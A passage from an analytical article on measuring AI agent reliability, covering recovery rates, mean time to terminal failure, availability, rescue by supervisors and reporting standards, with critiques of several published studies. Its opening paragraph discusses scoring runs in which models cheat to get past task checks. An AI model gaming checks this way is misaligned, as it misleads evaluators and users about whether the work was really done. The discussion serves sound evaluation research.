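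Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model delivers a legitimate solution when it is free to cheat, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets past the checks. Discarding the cheating runs amounts to censoring them to estimate what the model would do if it couldn't cheat. That estimate is right only if the model would have solved the task equally often in the runs where it cheated. This assumption is doubtful because a model may cheat mainly when it can't find a proper solution, and by Tsiatis's result it can't be tested from the scores alone. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

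Researchers could close the loopholes and run the same tasks again to see what the model does when it can't cheat. For the existing runs, they could report the share of legitimate successes, honest failures and cheating at each task length. Readers who want to use the model for honest work could then look at the share of legitimate successes, while those worried about it getting past checks could look at the share of cheating.

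## Putting recovery into a reliability estimate

A reliability estimate that stops at the first error treats every repaired error as the end of the run. The three-state chain lets us calculate the mean time to terminal failure, a better estimate because it counts a run as lost only when the agent can't recover. As before, q is the chance of an error at each working step, and r and b are the chances of recovery and terminal failure at each erring step.

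### The mean time to terminal failure

Every error ends in either recovery or terminal failure, and a share b/(r + b) of errors end in terminal failure. The expected number of errors in a run, including the fatal one, is therefore

(r + b)/b

The agent works for an average of 1/q steps before each error, and each error lasts an average of 1/(r + b) steps. Multiplying the number of errors by the length of one such cycle gives

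mean time to terminal failure = (r + b)/b × [1/q + 1/(r + b)] = (r + b)/(bq) + 1/b

The first term is the time the agent spends working and the second is the time it spends in error. With q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the average run has six errors and lasts 220 steps, 200 working and 20 in error. The first error comes after 33 steps on average. If the agent never recovered, its runs would last 53 steps on average.

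The probability that a working agent makes an error at the next step which later proves fatal is

qb/(r + b)

or 0.5% in the example. This is a good approximation to the long-run hazard of terminal failure if errors are short compared with the time between them. The exact figure is 0.46%, because an agent in this chain can't begin a new error while it is still in an old one.

Few runs last close to the mean time. Half of all runs fail by step 154, and one in ten lasts more than 500 steps.

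The formula assumes a constant recovery rate, although agents are less likely to recover from old errors than from new ones. A more general version avoids this assumption. If a share f of errors prove fatal and the average error lasts D steps, the mean time to terminal failure is

(1/q + D)/f

This version still assumes that the tenth error in a run is like the first, which may be wrong if early errors damage the agent's files or context.

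### Two agents with the same lifetime

A careful agent that repairs its errors slowly can last as long as a resilient one that errs three times as often:

| | Careful agent | Resilient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error per working step (q) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Chance of recovery per erring step (r) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chance of terminal failure per erring step (b) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean steps to the first error | 100 | 33 |
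| Errors per run | 2 | 6 |
| Share of errors repaired | 50% | 83% |
| Runs that survive 100 steps | 65% | 64% |
| Mean steps to terminal failure | 220 | 220 |

An analyst who looked only at the first error would consider the careful agent three times as reliable. On the desktop tasks that Duan and colleagues studied, the three models repaired between 46% and 66% of their errors, so repairing 83% would be high for current agents. But the comparison is loose, because an error left at the end of a short task isn't always fatal.

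The two agents can differ in usefulness even though their lifetimes are equal. Both spend an average of 20 steps in error, but the resilient agent spreads them over six errors and the careful agent over two. If each error means sending a customer a wrong email and then an apology, the careful agent is better.

The careful agent would also gain more from better recovery, because each extra recovery is followed by an average of 100 working steps, compared with 33 for the resilient agent. Raising the resilient agent's r by 0.20, to 0.45, extends its mean lifetime to 353 steps, while the same 0.20 increase extends the careful agent's to 620 steps.

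### Does survival depend mainly on recovery?

Wang and colleagues based their claim that it does on a comparison with no recovery at all, which in terms of mean lifetime is the difference between 220 steps and 53. If the agent already recovers from many of its errors, doubling r adds less to the mean lifetime than the other two changes, just as it did for survival at step 100:

| Change from q = 0.03, r = 0.25, b = 0.05 | Mean steps to terminal failure |
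|---|---|
| No change | 220 |
| Double r | 387 |
| Halve b | 407 |
| Halve q | 420 |

Doubling the recovery rate comes last for any starting values, not just these. The mean time can be written as (q + r + b)/(bq), and the three changes turn it into

- (q + 2r + b)/(bq) if r doubles
- (2q + 2r + b)/(bq) if b halves
- (q + 2r + 2b)/(bq) if q halves

The second is larger than the first by 1/b, and the third is larger than the first by 1/q.

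Better recovery helps proportionally most when an agent rarely recovers. In this example, each increase of 0.01 in r adds 6.7 steps to the mean, whatever the starting value, which is a large gain for an agent whose runs average 53 steps at r = 0. For that agent, raising r to 0.25 would increase the mean to 220 steps, while halving the error rate q would increase it only to 87 and halving b only to 73. But the gains from recovery are limited. Even if the agent immediately repaired every error that didn't kill the run at once, with r at 0.95, the mean would be 687 steps. Cutting q to a tenth of its value with r at 0.25 would raise the mean to 2,020.

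Recovery training aims to raise r, and idempotency keys lower b. Extra checks before each action may lower q, but they use steps, so the agent may complete less work in the same number of steps.

### Measuring the three rates

Published statistics about wrong steps don't translate directly into recovery rates. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents in its software engineering runs took a wrong step 3.0% of the time after a correct one and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If an analyst took the 40.4% figure to mean that software agents recover at about 60% of erring steps, the mean lifetime in the example would rise from 220 steps to 453.

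But an agent can take a correct step without recovering from its mistake. For example, an agent that is building a website in the wrong folder can write a good page there. In the same study, the agent never recovered to solve the task in 69.5% of the runs with a first mistake. The recovery rate has to count steps at which the agent removed the error or its effect, as the labels in ReInBench do.

Changes in accuracy during a run can mislead in a similar way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interpreted this as a rising hazard. The agents may have become more likely to err, but accuracy would also fall even if the rates stayed constant, provided that steps building on an earlier mistake count as inaccurate. In the three-state chain, the share of runs in the working state falls from 97%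 after one step to 58% after 100, although q never changes. To find out whether agents become more error-prone, an analyst should compare new errors per *working* step early and late in the run.

### Five failures are not many

The estimate of 220 steps comes from the earlier log of 1,000 working steps and 100 erring steps, which contained only five terminal failures. If q and r are held fixed and b varies across its 95% interval (1.64% to 11.28%), the mean time to terminal failure ranges from 601 steps down to 116.

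The other two rates add less uncertainty. Varying q over its 95% interval gives a range of about 160 to 315 steps, and varying r gives about 165 to 285. Labelling more recoveries would therefore make the estimate only slightly more precise unless the evaluator also observed more terminal failures. To estimate the mean to within about 20%, the evaluator would need roughly 70 terminal failures, or about 15,000 steps with this agent.

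Reliability is hardest to estimate for the most reliable agents. If the log had contained no terminal failures in its 100 erring steps, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence only that b was below about 3%. That would put the mean lifetime above 350 steps but set no upper limit on it.

These intervals assume that all runs share the same rates. In the earlier mixture of runs with error rates of 1% and 5%, the two types last 620 and 140 steps on average, for an overall mean of 380. An evaluator who saw only the first few steps of each run would estimate q at 3% and get a mean of 220. An evaluator with short tests should therefore report the share of runs that survive to a given step within the test, and treat any mean longer than the test as an extrapolation.

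### Availability

Engineers usually describe a system that breaks down and gets repaired by its availability, the share of time in which it works:

availability = MTBF/(MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures, measured here from the end of one breakdown to the start of the next, and MTTR is the mean time to recovery. A breakdown need not be terminal. The formula suits a web server that always recovers after a restart.

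For the resilient agent, MTBF is 33.3 steps and a typical error lasts 3.3, so availability is 91%. For the careful agent, the figures are 100 and 10 steps, which also give 91%. A third agent with q = 0.03, r = 0.299 and b = 0.001 would have an availability of 91% too, but its runs would last 11,000 steps on average, compared with 220 for the other two. The formula gives all three agents the same availability because it uses the length of errors but not the share that are fatal.

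The 91% describes runs that have not yet failed. If nobody restarts failed runs, the share of all runs that are working falls to 58% by step 100 for the resilient agent and eventually to zero. If someone does restart them, availability is meaningful again as long as it counts the time before the restart. For example, if an operator takes the equivalent of 100 steps to notice and replace a failed run, the average cycle lasts 320 steps, of which 200 are productive, so availability is 63%.

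Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, applied these measures to systems of several agents. He defined recovery time as the interval between the detection of a fault and the return of coherent reasoning, made up of the time to detect the drift, choose a response and carry it out. He also proposed a "normalized recovery ratio",

NRR = 1 − MTTR/MTBF

and proved that it is never higher than availability if periods of work and repair simply alternate. That proof has no terminal state.

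He tested the measures in 200 runs of a small workflow built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. The workflow searched a collection of news articles and flagged a fault if the best match scored below 0.6 for similarity to the query, or sometimes at random. It then chose one of four responses by weighted chance:

| Response | Median recovery time | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the tool | 4.46 seconds | 42 |
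| Make a new plan | 5.94 seconds | 93 |
| Roll back | 6.99 seconds | 44 |
| Ask a human to approve | 12.22 seconds | 21 |

The median recovery time over all 200 runs was 6.21 seconds. These times don't show how quickly real agents recover, because the program simulated the drift and the delays, including those for human approval. The faults were easy to produce, since the queries included "rollback sandbox audit snapshots" and "mttra and mtbf calculation", which news articles are unlikely to match. The 200 runs also contain 200 recoveries, so the experiment provides no evidence about faults that a system doesn't recover from.

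The reported MTBF was 6.73 seconds, which gives an NRR of 0.077. The paper concludes that the system spent about 8% of its time on corrections. But its own availability formula gives 6.73/(6.73 + 6.21), or 52%, so the system would have spent 48% of its time recovering. That share may be higher, because the paper's algorithm calculates MTBF from the intervals between faults. If those intervals include the recoveries, the system worked about 8% of the time and spent the other 92% recovering.

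### Don't success rates already include recovery?

A benchmark that checks only the final result gives full credit to an agent that made six errors and fixed them all. METR's time horizons also depend on whether the agent eventually completed the task. Both measures already reflect recovery, so measuring it separately may seem unnecessary.

The mean time to terminal failure doesn't require a count of recoveries either. The example log has 5 terminal failures in 1,100 steps, and 1,100/5 is 220 steps, the same as the formula gives. The two calculations agree whenever every error in the log has ended. Five failures in 1,100 steps give a 95% interval of about 94 to 678 steps for the mean, and labelling the 25 recoveries to estimate q, r and b separately doesn't narrow it.

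Final results are enough if an operator will use the same agent on the same kinds of tasks, with the same limits and the same supervision. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, provide a large set of such results. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three attempts per task under each of two scaffolds. They completed 23,392 runs in all and grouped the tasks by the time a person would need. These are the results with the standard scaffold:

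| Human time | Mean success rate | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 44.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 54.5% | 34.3% |

Someone choosing between Llama and Qwen for the longest tasks can pick Llama without knowing how either model recovers. The other scaffold, which gave the agent a scratchpad for notes, didn't raise any model's average partial-credit score on the two longer groups of tasks, and that result can also guide the choice of scaffold without recovery data.

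The curves are less useful for a different mix of tasks. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes sometimes needed only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar human length needed 15 to 25. Fewer calls give an agent fewer chances to err, so the time a person would need is a poor measure of the agent's exposure to failure.

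Khanal and colleagues also use the curves to argue that agents persist in their errors, since success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. For Qwen3 30B, they assume that tasks of 30 to 120 minutes take four times as long as the shortest ones and predict a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, compared with the observed 22%. But by their own definitions, the longer tasks take at least six times as long, and 0.758^6 is 19%. The observed rate is slightly better than that prediction. The curves can't show whether agents persist in their errors.

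Khanal and colleagues' closest measure of what happens during a run is "meltdown", a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses. The published threshold requires at least four different tools in five calls, so an agent that repeats one call forever would never count. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the two highest meltdown rates (19% and 13%) but also the best partial-credit scores. Some of the flagged runs may have been productive exploration, and others may have recovered. The researchers suggest restarting agents in meltdown from the last verified checkpoint with a fresh context, but they didn't test this.

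### When final results are not enough

A new step limit is the simplest case. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes a team whose refund agent passes 72% of its tests and who want to know how much a higher step limit would help. If the other 28% of runs had all failed terminally, a higher limit would not raise the pass rate. If 18% had failed terminally and 10% were still going, as in the chain with two endings, it could raise the pass rate to at most 82%. The current pass rate is the same in both cases, so the team also needs to know how many runs were unfinished and how many of those were in error.

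The runs in *Beyond pass@1* had a step limit, which the paper gives as 50 in one place and 70 in another. The software also stopped a run after 120,000 input tokens, or if the agent made the same call three times within six steps. Some of the agents stopped for repetition might have recovered, while others would have wasted the rest of their budget. Their later behavior wasn't observed, so we can't tell how a looser repetition rule would change success.

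In an open-ended role, such as running a shop or monitoring a server, an agent never reaches a final result. An operator can still count terminal failures, but must first decide what counts as one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the definition of "survival" for long-running agents among its open questions. The operator also bears the consequences of errors that the agent repairs. The resilient and careful agents have the same mean lifetime, but the resilient one gives customers or colleagues three times as many errors to deal with.

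Separate recovery data helps most when supervision changes after testing. An agent that did well in a test with a person watching may do much worse alone.

### Recovery by the agent and rescue from outside

Let u be the probability that outside help ends an error at the next step. Rescue then becomes a separate transition from erring to working, alongside self-recovery, and the mean time to terminal failure is

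(r + u + b)/(bq) + 1/b

If a supervisor rescues the agent at 20% of erring steps, so that u = 0.20, the result is:

| | Careful agent | Resilient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lifetime without rescue | 220 steps | 220 steps |
| Mean lifetime with rescue | 620 steps | 353 steps |
| Mean number of rescues per run | 4 | 4 |
| Steps per rescue | 155 | 88 |

The agents have the same mean lifetime and almost the same survival at step 100 without supervision, but with supervision the careful agent lasts much longer and needs help less often per step. A success rate measured without supervision would not show this difference.

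Counting rescues as self-recoveries causes the opposite mistake. If an evaluator tested the careful agent under supervision and counted every return to work as a recovery, they would estimate a recovery rate of 0.25 and a mean lifetime of 620 steps. Without supervision, the agent's runs would last only about a third as long.

Rescue is common enough in practice for this to matter. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) surveyed public reports on 50 systems that run AI agents. All 38 that it classes as practice systems had some form of retry or timeout, 37 could resume from a checkpoint, 37 had human approval and 34 had rollback or undo. An agent's return to work may therefore be due more to the surrounding software than to the model. Khanal and colleagues' software also helped by sending up to three reminders when a model replied without calling a tool.

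Whether an automatic retry counts as rescue depends on what the operator plans to deploy. If the retry program will always be there, it is part of the system, and its recoveries count toward the system's r. Someone who wants to compare models, or use one in different software, needs to count those recoveries separately. Recoveries that relied on human help should always be counted separately, because that help takes someone's time and may not be available at night.

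Removing the rescue term from the formula gives the right forecast for an unsupervised agent only if the rescued errors would otherwise have ended like the rest. People often help with the worst errors, so that assumption will usually be too optimistic. An evaluator can test it by withholding help from randomly chosen errors in a simulated environment, where a terminal failure does no harm.

### What an evaluation should report

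Pan and colleagues call average task success the least informative kind of reliability measure when evaluators report it alone, because it hides what happened during the runs, how much the system was used and how severe the failures were. They also argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure and a statement of the operating conditions. For an agent that can recover, an evaluation should report:

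- **Definitions and conditions.** These include the rules for when an error begins, when it ends and when a failure is terminal, together with the task mix, the limits and the version of the agent. Pan and colleagues recommend testing the affected parts again whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.
- **Exposure.** This means the number of runs, working steps and erring steps. Readers can then calculate q, r and b themselves and combine results from several studies.
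- **Errors and what became of them.** The evaluation should count self-recoveries, rescues by software, rescues by people, terminal failures and errors still open when observation ended. Leaving out the open errors would make recovery look faster than it is.
- **Recovery times as well as recovery shares.** In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game with a persistent world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but often needed extensive trial and error. They did worse at remembering details when no error message prompted them, so announced and silent errors need separate figures. Pan and colleagues also recommend measuring the time to detect a failure.
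- **How runs ended.** The cumulative incidence of success and of each kind of failure should appear at several stated steps, with the share of runs still going. An evaluation of an open-ended role should also give the expected number of errors by those steps.
- **Variation between tasks.** Duan and colleagues looked at tasks on which at least one of three models repaired all its errors. All three models did so on only 7.8% of these tasks, and just one did on 52.9%. An average recovery rate may therefore be a poor guide to a particular job, and repeated runs on each task would show how poor.
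- **The mean time to terminal failure, with its interval and the number of failures behind it.** "220 steps, from 5 failures" tells a reader how little the estimate has to rest on. If the mean is longer than the longest run in the test, the evaluation should say so.
- **Severity.** Pan and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. They warn that most agent failures are minor while a few are catastrophic, so the worst failures also need individual descriptions. A repaired error can belong among them if it did serious harm before the agent repaired it.
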